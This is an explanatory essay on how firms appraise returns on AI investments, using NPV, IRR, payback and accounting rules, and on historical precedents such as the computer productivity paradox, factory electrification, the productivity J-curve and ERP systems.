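# How Firms Evaluate the Returns on AI and What That Implies for the Pace of Deployment

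## How does a firm decide whether an investment pays?

Capital budgeting, or investment appraisal, is how a firm chooses which projects to fund. A manager estimates what a machine, a building or a piece of software will cost and what it will earn or save. Someone with authority over the money then approves or rejects the project. Firms appraise artificial intelligence (AI), such as a system that answers customers' questions, in much the same way. But AI is hard to appraise because much of the cost comes from changing how people work, and nobody knows how large the gain is until staff have used the system for some time.

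Financial scrutiny, meaning the budgets, approval rules and reviews a firm uses to control spending and check results, could slow the deployment of AI. It could also steer AI towards work where the savings are easy to count, or have little effect because employees and executives bypass it. For a time, many firms asked for little proof of returns. According to PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (2026), a trade-press article, companies spent two years urging employees to use bigger models and to use AI more, and treated consumption as a success in itself. That habit was changing by July 2026.

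### Four measures

Return on investment (ROI) is the net gain from a project divided by its cost. A project that costs $100,000 and brings in $130,000 has an ROI of 30%. ROI doesn't account for how long the gain takes, so 30% could describe a gain made in one year or in ten.

Net present value (NPV) puts the dates back. It is the sum of a project's future gains and costs, each discounted to today's money:

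$$\text{NPV} = -C_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{G_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

$C_0$ is the initial outlay, $G_t$ the net gain in year $t$, $T$ the last year of the project and $r$ the discount rate, or what the money could earn elsewhere at similar risk. The textbook rule, as the educational publisher OpenStax gives it, is to accept a project with a positive NPV and reject one with a negative one.

The hurdle rate is the minimum yearly return a firm demands before it approves a project. *Measuring Return on Investments*, a finance textbook chapter, ties it to the cost of capital, the return that a firm's lenders and shareholders require. Many firms set their hurdle rate above their cost of capital. A firm can use its hurdle rate as $r$ in the formula, or it can calculate the internal rate of return (IRR), the discount rate at which NPV is zero, and check that the IRR exceeds the hurdle rate.

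The payback period is the time a project takes to earn back its initial outlay. It is the simplest of the four measures but also the crudest, because it ignores any cash flows after the outlay is recovered and, as OpenStax points out, the time value of money.

### One project, several verdicts

Suppose a retailer is considering an AI system for customer service. The system costs $1.0m upfront, mostly to integrate it with the firm's order and billing records and to retrain staff. The net gains are small in the first year, while staff learn to use the system, and then grow.

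| Year | Cash flow ($m) | Running total ($m) | Value today at 10% ($m) | Value today at 30% ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.182 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.413 | 0.296 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.451 | 0.273 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.410 | 0.210 |
| Sum | 0.9 | | +0.46 | −0.07 |

At a discount rate of 10%, the NPV is about +$0.46m, so the retailer should go ahead. At 30%, it is about −$0.07m, so the retailer should not. The IRR, the discount rate at which the NPV is zero, is about 26.6%. After two years the system still has $0.3m to earn back, which takes another six months, so the payback period is two and a half years. A firm that requires payback within two years would therefore reject a project that a firm discounting at 10% would accept. The ROI over four years is 90% whatever the discount rate, so it doesn't settle whether to invest.

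All these verdicts rest on the same forecast, so executives can agree about what the system can do and still reach different ones. They differ in how much weight they give to years three and four, which supply 59% of the discounted gains at a 10% discount rate but which a two-year payback rule leaves out. Any technology that needs a long adjustment period will fare badly under such a rule.

The forecast may be wrong about when the gains arrive or how large they are. At a 10% discount rate, a one-year delay to all the gains would cut the NPV to about $0.32m, so the project would still pay. Overestimating the gains is a greater risk, because the NPV falls to zero if they turn out 31% smaller than forecast.

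### From business case to review

*An exploratory study of the post-audit practices of large UK organisations* describes the usual sequence as proposal, appraisal, selection, implementation, completion and a post-audit, which is a later check of results against the forecast. The most detailed evidence on who decides comes from a survey of 115 chief financial officers (CFOs) of Western European firms with several lines of business, reported by Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2024) in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*. The answers date from 2010, and more than half came from German-speaking countries. They describe the process that AI proposals now go through, but not how firms have adapted it since.

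A proposal normally starts with the people who will use the money. In the retailer's case, the head of customer service would write the business case, a document that states the cost, the expected gains and the risks. Starting there makes sense, since 71% of the CFOs agreed that divisional managers know more about their own businesses than headquarters does. But although nearly all divisions supplied forecasts of cash flow or NPV, only about a third of the CFOs considered such forecasts relatively reliable, and 51% thought them too high. More than half of the CFOs used inflated hurdle rates to correct for this. A 30% hurdle for the retailer's project might therefore reflect a suspicion that the head of customer service has overstated the gains, and have little to do with the firm's cost of capital.

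Even an honest manager struggles to estimate the return on an AI investment. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the economics of adopting language models, calculates savings as the cost of running a process without the language model minus the cost with it. It then subtracts the one-off costs of new workflows, software set-up and training, which are hard to estimate and vary so much between companies that the paper leaves each firm to supply its own figure. It also subtracts the expected cost of the language model's misses, calculated as the rate at which they occur times the average loss from each. A firm that leaves out this cost will overstate its return.

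Provost and Ipeirotis (2026), in *AI Strategy*, argue that a simple ROI estimate can fail to separate good AI projects from bad ones. Their example is Compass, an American residential property brokerage that had two AI products, both with keen backers. One recommended likely home sellers for agents to approach, and it came to account for at least $100m a year in gross commission revenue. Compass rightly shelved the other, a pricing tool built around how long a home would stay on the market. Provost and Ipeirotis propose separate, coarse ratings for the value if the project succeeds, the likelihood of success and the investment required. This seems sensible, since a single ROI figure can hide the fact that a project has a large potential payoff but poor odds. However, one firm's experience is weak evidence for a general method, and it is easier to see which project deserved the money once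 the results are known.

Who approves the proposal depends mostly on its size. In 97% of the firms that Hoang and colleagues surveyed, headquarters decided on major investments. Projects needed its approval above a median threshold of €0.5m, ranging from €0.1m among smaller firms to €2m among larger ones. The retailer's $1.0m system would go to headquarters in the median firm, but a division of a typical large firm could approve it alone. On average, 39% of yearly capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters. *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms* (Graham, Harvey and Puri, 2015) found a similar pattern in a survey of more than 1,000 chief executives of US-based companies. They delegated investment decisions the most and mergers the least, which fits the idea that chief executives delegate decisions when they need information from managers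 below them.

Headquarters approved 78% of the proposals it received, but this doesn't show that scrutiny is weak, because weaker proposals may never have reached it. The median firm's headquarters received only 20 proposals a year, and Hoang and colleagues suggest that managers may submit only their most promising ideas to protect their reputations. If so, much of the effect of a strict rule falls on projects that nobody writes up, and a count of rejected AI proposals would miss it.

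Firms don't decide by formula alone. About 70% of the CFOs rated IRR and NPV as very or highly important in allocating capital, and 64% said the same of payback. More of them gave that rating to headquarters' own strategic information (83%), the divisional manager's abilities (79%) and the firm's capacity to carry out the project (79%). Payback mattered more where headquarters knew less, and 80% of firms whose businesses were unrelated to each other rated it highly. Graham and colleagues found that executives rank projects by NPV and look at the timing of cash flows, but also go by the manager's reputation and their own "gut feel". A well-regarded head of customer service might therefore get the AI system approved despite a mediocre NPV.

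After approval, the project needs a place in a budget, the spending plan that finance staff typically agree with each division once a year. The divisional manager then runs the project and answers for overspending. According to the British study, many organisations ignore the post-audit, a later check on whether the project delivered its expected gains. Only 44% of the CFOs rated post-audits as very or highly important for keeping forecasts honest. Hoang and colleagues suggest this may be because firms dislike abandoning projects and because it is hard to tell a biased forecast from bad luck. A firm that skips the post-audit learns little from its first AI project that could improve its appraisal of the second, and the difficulty of measuring AI's gains makes learning harder still.

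### Subscriptions, token bills and integration projects

A firm can pay for the same AI model through operating spending or capital spending. It deducts operating spending from profit at once, while capital spending buys an asset whose cost it spreads over years. The approval process above mainly controls capital spending, and much AI spending does not go through it.

A monthly subscription is the easiest to approve. If the retailer buys 200 staff a chatbot licence at $30 a month, it spends $72,000 a year. A department head can often pay that from an existing operating budget and cancel the subscription if it disappoints. Because the retailer spends almost nothing up front, there is hardly a payback period to calculate. International accounting standards also treat access to a supplier's online software as a service that the customer receives over the contract, rather than as a software asset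 (IFRS Foundation, *Configuration or Customisation Costs in a Cloud Computing Arrangement*, 2021).

A metered bill is also operating spending, but it rises whenever employees use the system more, because suppliers charge by the token, the small unit of text by which they meter the use of language models. O'Connell (2026), in *How to Budget for AI Even When the Bill Keeps Changing*, advises firms to plan for AI as a variable cost rather than a standard subscription. Neely (2026), in *The 2027 AI budget is about inference, not licences*, cites one vendor's estimate of about $6.6m a year for a company of 1,000 people undergoing a serious transformation, with licences making up 7%, metered use 80%, and coaching and change management 13%. These figures come from one seller's model and are not a benchmark. The vendor's recommended controls are more informative. It suggests capping tokens and holding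 a reserve of 25 to 30%, because success pushes the bill over budget. Such caps limit how much AI a firm uses once it has started, but don't stop it from starting.

A large integration project goes through the full approval process, and accounting rules then divide its costs between capital and expenses. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board issued a standard in September 2025 that requires a firm to start capitalising the costs of software for its own use, or recording them as an asset, once management has committed the funds and the project will probably be completed and used as intended. RSM's *FASB Modernizes the Accounting for Internal-Use Software Costs* (2025) gives the example of a firm installing an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which runs its accounts, orders, stock and staffing from one shared database. Because the product is established, the firm can capitalise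 eligible costs from the day it signs the contract. If the software is novel, as in RSM's example of a new AI engine, the firm must charge costs against profit until coding and testing have resolved the uncertainty about its development. The standard takes effect for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2027, according to KPMG's *FASB issues final ASU on software cost accounting* (2026).

Deloitte's *Cloud Computing Arrangements* notes that US firms can capitalise the pay of staff for time spent directly on implementing a cloud system, but must expense training and most data conversion as they occur. Suppose that $0.6m of the retailer's $1.0m qualifies as capital and the firm spreads it evenly over four years. First-year profit then falls by $0.35m, after counting the $0.2m gain. If none of it qualifies, profit falls by $0.8m. The cash flows are the same in both cases, and so is the NPV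 if tax is ignored, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may care a great deal about the difference in profit.

### What the firm gains and what the economy gains

Controls can affect whether a firm starts using AI or how much it uses, so it helps to distinguish breadth of adoption from depth. Breadth is the share of firms that use a technology at all, and depth is how much each of them uses it. The retailer adds to breadth when one team takes out a subscription, and to depth when the AI system handles most customer queries. Adoption figures therefore depend on what counts as use. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) classifies 21% of these companies as advanced users in 2025: 11% with AI deeply integrated into their business processes and 10% using it to produce goods or deliver services. That is a different measure from the share of firms with any AI subscription.

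Productivity is a further step away from the firm's accounts. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. Economists usually calculate its growth as a remainder:

$$\Delta \ln A = \Delta \ln Y - \alpha\,\Delta \ln K - (1-\alpha)\,\Delta \ln L$$

where $A$ is TFP, $Y$ output, $K$ capital, $L$ hours worked and $\alpha$ the share of income that goes to capital, often about a third. If output and capital both grow by 3% while hours stay the same, labour productivity grows by 3% but TFP by only about 2%, because the extra capital accounts for the rest.

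A firm approves a project based on its private return, the gain the firm keeps, which can be larger or smaller than the gain to the economy. Suppose the retailer's yearly $0.6m comes from customers who leave a competitor to get faster answers. The NPV is unchanged, but much of the gain is the competitor's loss. If the money comes from saved staff hours, the economy gains to the extent that those people produce something else. And if every retailer buys the same system and competition drives prices down, almost all of the gain may go to customers rather than the firms.

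The study of S&P 500 firms offers tentative evidence of such a gap. Among companies with deeply integrated AI, profitability fell and then rose, in a J-curve, but the regressions showed little effect on productivity. These are associations within a group of very large firms, and productivity may be slower to respond. Still, a finance director could reasonably conclude from the later part of the curve that AI pays, even though the same companies show little associated gain in output per hour.

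## Why did the returns on computers take years to appear?

Spending on computers raised the same doubts a generation before spending on AI did. Computing power in the US economy grew more than a hundredfold between 1970 and the early 1990s, yet labour productivity growth slowed from over 3% a year in the 1960s to roughly 1% in the 1980s. In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox.

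*The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) reviewed the early research on information technology (IT), most of which was discouraging. Loveman estimated from data on 60 manufacturing business units that computers added roughly nothing to output over five years. Morrison and Berndt estimated that an extra dollar spent on IT in US manufacturing brought in only about 80 cents of value. Roach calculated that output per production worker rose by 16.9% between the mid-1970s and 1986, while output per information worker fell by 6.6%. Brynjolfsson didn't accept Roach's inference, because a firm can have more office staff for each unit of output and still be more productive, for example if scheduling software lets it replace two lorry drivers with one clerk.

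Firms kept buying computers anyway, but this is only weak evidence that the computers were profitable, because the buyers often hadn't checked. Brynjolfsson cites a 1991 review by Clemons that found little formal analysis in how major companies justified their IT investments.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Brynjolfsson sorted the proposed explanations into four groups: mismeasurement, lags, redistribution and mismanagement.

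The mismeasurement explanation is that the gains were real but the statistics missed them. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index, which accounts poorly for changes in quality, variety and speed. A clothing maker that uses computers to offer more colours and sizes has higher unit costs, so it looks less productive than one that makes a single kind of shirt. Cash machines can lower a bank's measured productivity if customers write fewer cheques and statisticians count cheques as output. Baily and Gordon estimated that correcting such problems would add 2.3% a year to productivity in US finance, insurance and property between 1973 and 1987. Sceptics replied that the quality of service had fallen by many measures, and they doubted that more variety, such as six dozen brands of breakfast cereal, was worth much to consumers.

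Returns lag because people and organisations have to learn. Many executives in one survey expected IT to take as long as five years to pay off. An early econometric study by Brynjolfsson and others found that IT's effects on how firms organised themselves were strongest after two to three years.

Redistribution would mean computers helped one firm at another's expense. Better market research may win customers from a competitor without raising total output, much as faster answers did for the retailer in the earlier example.

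According to the mismanagement explanation, computers really didn't pay off, and managers bought them anyway. The managers may have been building up slack in their firms, or following rules of thumb from a time when information was scarce. Gathering all the available information before making a decision was good advice in 1960, but following it could overwhelm a manager who had a computer.

| Explanation | Firms that buy computers | The whole economy | As time passes |
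|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasurement | Real gains, partly missing from the accounts | Real gains, mostly missing from the statistics | The gap lasts until statisticians improve their methods |
| Lags | Poor results, then good ones | Poor results, then good ones | Gains grow with the years since purchase |
| Redistribution | Higher sales and profits | No gain, because competitors lose as much | No change |
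| Mismanagement | No gain | No gain | No gain unless managers change how they use IT |

Brynjolfsson suspected that measurement problems accounted for most of the paradox. But he also pointed out that, regardless of the four explanations, the stock of computers was too small for national statistics to show whether it was productive. In the early 1990s the country's entire stock of IT was worth about 10% of a year's gross national product (GNP). If it earned a 20% return, it raised GNP by about 2%. Firms had taken some 30 years to build up that stock, so it had added only about 0.06 percentage points to growth in an average year. Any return between −20% and +40% would have changed yearly growth by no more than about 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from the effects of oil prices, recessions and other factors. Brynjolfsson expected the effect to show up soon if computers were productive,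 because the stock was growing fast.

### What studies of individual firms found

Data on individual firms don't have this problem, because some firms buy far more computers than others. In *Paradox Lost?*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1996) used data on 367 large firms from 1987 to 1991 to estimate a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its computers, other capital and labour. An extra dollar of computer capital went with about 81 cents of extra output a year before depreciation, at least as much as an extra dollar of other capital. Spending on computer staff also did at least as well as spending on other labour and expenses. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference from earlier studies, which had used similar models but found lower returns, to newer and more plentiful data. They concluded that the paradox had disappeared by 1991, at least among these firms.

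The size of the return is a puzzle. Even if a firm has to replace its computers every three years because they wear out or become obsolete, an 81% gross return leaves a net return of about 48% a year. Firms that could earn this much just by buying computers should have bought more of them until the return fell to a normal level. One possibility is that well-run firms both buy more computers and produce more. Another is that some of the measured return came from other things the firm had paid for that the data left out, such as training or a new way of handling orders.

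*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000 draft; final version 2003) examined these possibilities with data on 527 large US firms between 1987 and 1994. It tested whether firms whose computer stock grew faster also had faster productivity growth. Using changes within each firm removes any permanent advantage of well-run firms. Over one year, the productivity gain was about what a normal return on the computers would produce. Over five to seven years, it was up to five times as large.

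Some of the increase could be a statistical effect. Errors in counting a firm's computers distort one-year comparisons more than long ones, so they would hide part of the short-run effect. But such errors can't easily explain why the long-run effect is several times what the computers alone should have earned. A more natural explanation is that firms spent the intervening years making the complementary investments a new technology needs to be profitable, in training, data, software integration and reorganised work. The long comparison includes the return on all of these in the measured return on computers. This doesn't mean that a firm would multiply its gains by buying computers and waiting, or that the total return was unusually high once the cost of the other investments is counted.

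Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, looked for the complementary investment directly. They combined data on the computers of about 300 large US firms with a survey of how each firm organised its work, including whether it used self-managing teams and how much say employees had over the pace and method of their jobs. Firms with more computers tended to give employees more autonomy and to employ more skilled people, and computers contributed more to output in the firms that did so. The survey recorded the organisation of work only once, in the mid-1990s, so it can't show whether the firms reorganised because of their computers or already worked in a way that suited computers.

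An older result fits the same account. Cron and Sobol studied 138 medical supply wholesalers in the early 1980s and found heavy users of computers among both the best and the worst performers. Brynjolfsson thought this suggested that the analysis had left out an important variable, and an obvious candidate is how work was organised. He cites the investment manager Batterymarch as a firm that got this right. It used IT to restructure the whole process of managing investments, while others added computers to the process they already had.

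Together, these studies are strong evidence against mismanagement as a general explanation and in favour of lags. They provide much less evidence about redistribution. A firm that takes customers from its competitors will show a high return in firm-level data, and those competitors may have bought fewer computers. Only data for whole industries or the whole economy can determine how much of the return came from redistribution.

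### Electric motors and the layout of factories

Electricity, like computers, required firms to reorganise work. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes the switch from steam to electricity in American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to place the machines according to how much power they needed, and often stacked them on several floors to keep the shafts short.

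Many of the first factories to electrify put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts that drove the machines. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-story factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

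The shift to electric power in US factories took about 40 years. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing was then about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David attributed around half of that increase, in a statistical sense, to the spread of electric motors.

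Much of the delay in electrifying factories was sensible. An owner with a sound building and a working steam engine would have had to scrap both to get the full benefit, and the saving often didn't justify the cost until the old plant wore out. A net present value (NPV) calculation would have led to the same decision. Slow deployment alone therefore doesn't show that firms misjudged a technology.

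The comparison with electrification offers an explanation for the delay but doesn't predict its length, and David himself warned against pressing it too far. A firm can redesign its billing process without putting up a new building, so computers, and whatever technologies follow them, need not also take 40 years.

### Did the late 1990s settle the question?

US labour productivity growth picked up by about one percentage point a year in the second half of the 1990s. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) used growth accounting, which leaves TFP as a remainder, and attributed about two-thirds of the pickup to IT. This was partly because firms had equipped their workers with more of it and partly because the computer industry had become much better at making it. The stock of computers had become large enough to affect national productivity growth, as Brynjolfsson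 had expected in 1993.

But growth accounting supports this conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because it assumes that computers earn a normal return rather than measuring what they do for the firms that use them. It calculates their contribution by multiplying their share of income by the growth in the stock of computers. If firms had wasted half of their computers, IT's estimated contribution would have been the same, and the waste would have appeared as lower TFP.

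In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?*, Gordon (2000) found that, after allowing for the economic boom, productivity growth had accelerated in the manufacture of durable goods, including computers themselves. He found no sign of acceleration in the other 88% of the economy, where firms used most of the computers. On this evidence, the productivity gains had come from making computers rather than using them.

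Gordon's result is hard to reconcile with the firm-level studies. One possible explanation is that heavy users of computers gained at the expense of other firms, so their sectors saw no overall gain. Another is that the gains were delayed because complementary investments were still absorbing staff time in the late 1990s and holding down measured output. Economists later modeled this second possibility.

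### The productivity J-curve

The productivity J-curve is a fall in measured productivity while firms make investments to complement a new technology, followed by a rise when those investments produce returns. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson set out the model in a 2018 working paper, *The Productivity J-Curve*, and argued that any technology that changes how most firms work will tend to produce such a curve.

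Suppose some of a firm's staff spend part of the year redesigning how it handles orders. The firm pays them, so their hours count as an input. They produce a better routine, but the firm doesn't sell it, its accountants don't record it as an asset and national statisticians don't count it as output. The firm therefore seems to be getting less out of the same number of people. In later years the routine lets staff handle more orders. Output rises without any increase in recorded inputs, so the statistics then overstate the firm's efficiency.

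The same reasoning gives a formula. Let $Y$ be measured output, $U$ the year's unmeasured investment in routines and skills, $H$ the stock of such intangible capital, and $\rho$ the amount that each unit of $H$ adds to output in a year. True output is $Y + U$, and it can grow for three reasons: more measured labour and capital ($\Delta X$), more intangible capital ($\rho\,\Delta H$) or greater efficiency ($\Delta T$):

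$$\Delta Y + \Delta U = \Delta X + \rho\,\Delta H + \Delta T$$

A statistician who sees neither $U$ nor $H$ attributes $\Delta Y - \Delta X$ to TFP. Rearranging the equation shows that this equals $\Delta T + \rho\,\Delta H - \Delta U$. Dividing by $Y$ gives the error in TFP growth:

$$g_{\text{measured}} - g_{\text{true}} = \frac{\rho\,\Delta H - \Delta U}{Y}$$

Measured growth is too low while hidden investment is rising quickly. It is too high once that investment levels off or falls and the hidden capital is at work. (The published model also corrects the share of income that statisticians assign to capital, which this version leaves out.)

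A hypothetical firm has fixed staff and equipment that can produce 100 units of goods a year. For three years it diverts some of their effort to new routines, and each unit of effort diverted adds 0.25 units to output in every later year. In the last column, the firm diverts the same effort, but the routines turn out to be useless.

| Year | Hidden investment | Hidden capital at start of year | Measured output | Measured output if the routines fail |
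|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 95 | 94 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 100.5 | 98 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 103 | 100 |

Measured inputs are constant, so measured TFP changes by the same percentage as measured output. It falls by 5% in two years and ends 3% above where it started. Between years 2 and 3, hidden capital grows by 6 and hidden investment falls by 4, so the error in measured TFP growth is (0.25 × 6 + 4) / 95, or about 5.8%, which accounts for the whole measured rise. True efficiency never changes. The firm has invested 12 units and earned 3 a year on them, as it might have done with a new machine.

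In practice, routines need upkeep. If the firm had to spend 2 units a year on refresher training and software repairs, measured output would settle at 101. Measured growth would be correct again from then on, because nothing unmeasured would be changing.

### How large was the hidden investment?

Nobody records $U$ or $H$, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred them from share prices. If a firm owns $1m of software and has spent another $9m on making good use of it, investors should be willing to pay for both. A regression of firms' market values on their recorded assets will then find about $10 of market value for each dollar of software. Call this ratio the multiplier, $m$. With $I$ as recorded investment in software, $g_I$ as its growth rate and $g_K$ as the growth rate of capital overall, the understatement of TFP growth is:

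$$g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{measured}} = (m - 1)\,\frac{I}{Y}\,(g_I - g_K)$$

Suppose that software investment is 2% of output and grows by 8% a year while capital as a whole grows by 3%. With a multiplier of 10, measured TFP growth is too low by 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 percentage points a year. With a multiplier of 3, it is too low by only 0.2 points. If growth in software investment slows to 1% a year and the multiplier is again 10, measured TFP growth becomes too high by about 0.4 points.

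The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) puts US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official figure, after adjusting for intangibles related to computer hardware and software. The missing output is very large, but it consists of assets inside firms rather than goods that households could have bought.

The estimate is also uncertain. The 2018 draft, which also adjusted for research and development (R&D), put the gap at the same date at 22%. For R&D, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data from individual firms, which gave a multiplier of between about two and three. They had no comparable data for software and hardware, so they assumed a multiplier of 10, guided by an earlier estimate of about 12 with a standard error of 4. The conventional 95% range around that earlier estimate is about 4 to 20. Since the adjustment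 is proportional to $m - 1$, the hidden investment could be a third of the central estimate or about twice as large.

In the draft's estimates, the three kinds of investment were at different stages. R&D spending had grown steadily for decades, so the hidden investment and the hidden capital roughly cancelled out and the correction was negligible. Hardware investment had slowed, so by 2016 measured TFP growth was about 0.2 percentage points too high. Software investment was still growing fast, which made measured growth 0.86 points too low by the end of that year.

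Perhaps the most surprising estimate is that software-related investment held measured TFP growth down by as much as 1.6 points in the late 1990s, even though measured productivity was booming. If so, the boom happened while firms were still on the downward part of the software J-curve rather than the upswing, and true growth was faster than measured growth.

The same correction does not explain the slowdown that followed. Measured TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, and many economists hoped that hidden investment would account for the decline. With the draft's adjustment, growth fell from 2.53% to 0.85%, a drop of 1.68 percentage points rather than 1.23. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that this result depends on a constant multiplier. The level of productivity can therefore be much higher than measured because of a J-curve, without the J-curve explaining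 a decade of slow growth.

### What would count against a J-curve?

A J-curve can excuse almost any disappointing result, because supporters of a technology that hasn't produced returns yet can always answer that firms are still investing. The last column of the example shows why this answer is hard to refute at first. Useless routines and useful ones produce the same fall in year 1 and nearly the same in year 2. The recovery in years 3 and 4 proves little, because output also recovers when a firm stops wasting its employees' time, so only a rise above the old level shows that the routines were useful.

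The model can't distinguish valuable hidden investment from mismanagement, because it assumes that hidden investments are worth what they cost. This is a standard assumption about firms that maximise profit. Share prices offer some check, since investors shouldn't pay for useless routines. But investors can be as wrong about a new technology as managers are, and a stock market bubble would look like a large stock of hidden capital. In the draft, the estimated value of a dollar of R&D varied considerably from year to year.

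Several findings would nonetheless weaken the case for a J-curve in a particular technology. One is that firms made no complementary investments. If a firm bought licences but trained nobody and left its processes alone, hidden investment cannot explain its poor results. Training hours, consultants' bills and staff time spent on redesign would show whether the investment took place, without relying on share prices. The amount of hidden investment also has to be plausible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that AI could account for the shortfall in US output growth in 2017 only if hidden investment was 2.7 to 4.1 times the recorded investment in AI.

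The argument would also be weaker if gains did not grow with time. *Computing Productivity* tested this fairly by comparing one-year and seven-year effects, since the gains from the computers of the early 1990s might not have grown. Measured productivity should also rise above its previous path within a few years after spending on the new technology levels off. If it doesn't, the spending was probably wasted. This second test could not be applied to software because investment in it kept growing. Measured by the level of TFP, software's J-curve began in the 1990s and had not turned up by 2017, and the model allows the payoff to be delayed for as long as investment keeps growing. A forecaster who relies on a J-curve should therefore say in advance when the upswing will come.

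*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) tested the model beyond the United States, using similar regressions on listed firms in France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom as well as the United States for 2006–2020. It covered three kinds of intangible: R&D, software and organisational capital, the last estimated from firms' selling and administrative costs. It found that hidden investment had lowered measured TFP growth in the United States by up to 1.6 percentage points, 1.4 of them related to software. The effect was much smaller in the other four countries, where firms had also bought computers but had apparently spent far less on reorganising around them.

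This is a problem for the view that hidden investment explains weak productivity everywhere, since productivity also slowed in Europe and Japan. Among the separate intangibles, only organisational capital in the United Kingdom showed a clear example of a full J, with measured growth too low by as much as 0.8 points and then too high after 2018. The US series had not turned up by the end of the sample. Bounfour and colleagues think the later US recovery supports their estimates. Productivity grew by 2.1% a year in the business cycle that began in late 2019, against 1.5% in the one before. But the pandemic and much else happened in those years, so we can't identify the cause from faster growth alone.

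Their data are also weak because they had no figures for each firm's software and estimated them from the industry average. Where a country's result implied negative hidden investment, they treated it as an anomaly and replaced it with the estimate for all five countries. They report that assuming zero hidden investment in those cases does not change their conclusions. This is reassuring, but setting aside unfavourable results makes the test of the theory more lenient.

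Gordon's objection is more basic. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that digital technology has done less for living standards than running water, electricity, cars and washing machines did. If he is right, there is no large payoff still to come and slow growth needs no special explanation. The evidence from firms doesn't refute him, because computers can earn a good return for the firms that buy them and still raise living standards less than electricity did. A large stock of hidden capital doesn't refute him either, if much of it went into winning customers from competitors.

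*Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) compares US manufacturing industries that invested heavily in IT with those that didn't, leaving out the industries that make computers. If computers raise productivity with a lag, the heavy users should have pulled ahead by the 2000s. The paper finds little evidence of this after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did grow faster, output was falling and employment was falling even more. An industry that loses 10% of its output and 15% of its workers, for example, records a 6% gain in output per worker. We would expect output to rise instead if a new technology had cut costs and won new customers.

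This result is strong evidence against a general, delayed payoff from computers in manufacturing. But service industries used over 80% of IT when Brynjolfsson wrote his review, and statisticians measure output least accurately in those industries. Falling employment also doesn't mean that manufacturers were wrong to invest, because a firm that needs fewer workers for each unit of output may earn an excellent return on its computers even as its industry shrinks.

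## What did ERP systems and automation return?

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, factory robots and software that automates office routines are closer precedents for AI projects than computers in general. Researchers can often tell when a firm adopted one of them and compare the firm before and after. The early studies of computers counted every machine a firm owned, so they can't show how a single large project turned out.

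### What a firm pays for when it buys ERP

Before ERP, a large firm typically ran separate programs for its accounts, stock, production and staff. An ERP system replaces them with modules that share one database. Information entered in one place automatically updates related information everywhere else (Davenport 1998). When a salesperson enters an order, the system can change the production plan, adjust stock levels, check the customer's credit and issue an invoice.

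This works only if every department records things in the same way and on time. A warehouse manager who used to correct the stock count on Fridays has to correct it at once, because sales staff now promise deliveries based on it. The software also has its own way of handling each task. When Allied Waste, an American waste company, abandoned its system, its chief executive said a main concern was that the supplier, the German company SAP, expected customers to change their business to suit the software.

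Most of the cost therefore lies outside the software. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, put a typical installation at about $15m and divide the cost as follows:

| Item | Share of cost | Amount in a $15m project |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants, mostly for set-up and customisation | 60% | $9.0m |
| Software licences | 16% | $2.4m |
| Hardware | 14% | $2.1m |
| Training and other internal staff costs | 10% | $1.5m |

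For every dollar the firm spent on licences, it spent more than five on other things. The true ratio may be higher, since few budgets include the hours that department heads spend debating how the new system should work. These figures are for large firms, and smaller ones paid much less.

On average, installation took 21 months and benefits began after 31. On that schedule, a firm that wanted its $15m back within five years needed net gains of about $6.2m a year once benefits started. An average ERP project could not have met a two-year payback rule. Yet over 60% of multinational firms had installed ERP by the time Hitt and colleagues wrote. Either many of them did not apply such a rule to ERP, or they expected the gains much sooner than they got them.

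### Did ERP pay?

Hitt and colleagues matched SAP's record of its American licence sales from 1986 to 1998 to the accounts of listed companies, about 350 of which had adopted the system. Adopters produced between 1.7% and 4.2% more than other firms from the same labour and capital. Investors also valued adopters about 13% more highly relative to their assets, although the gap was under 3% among the largest firms after controlling for their computers.

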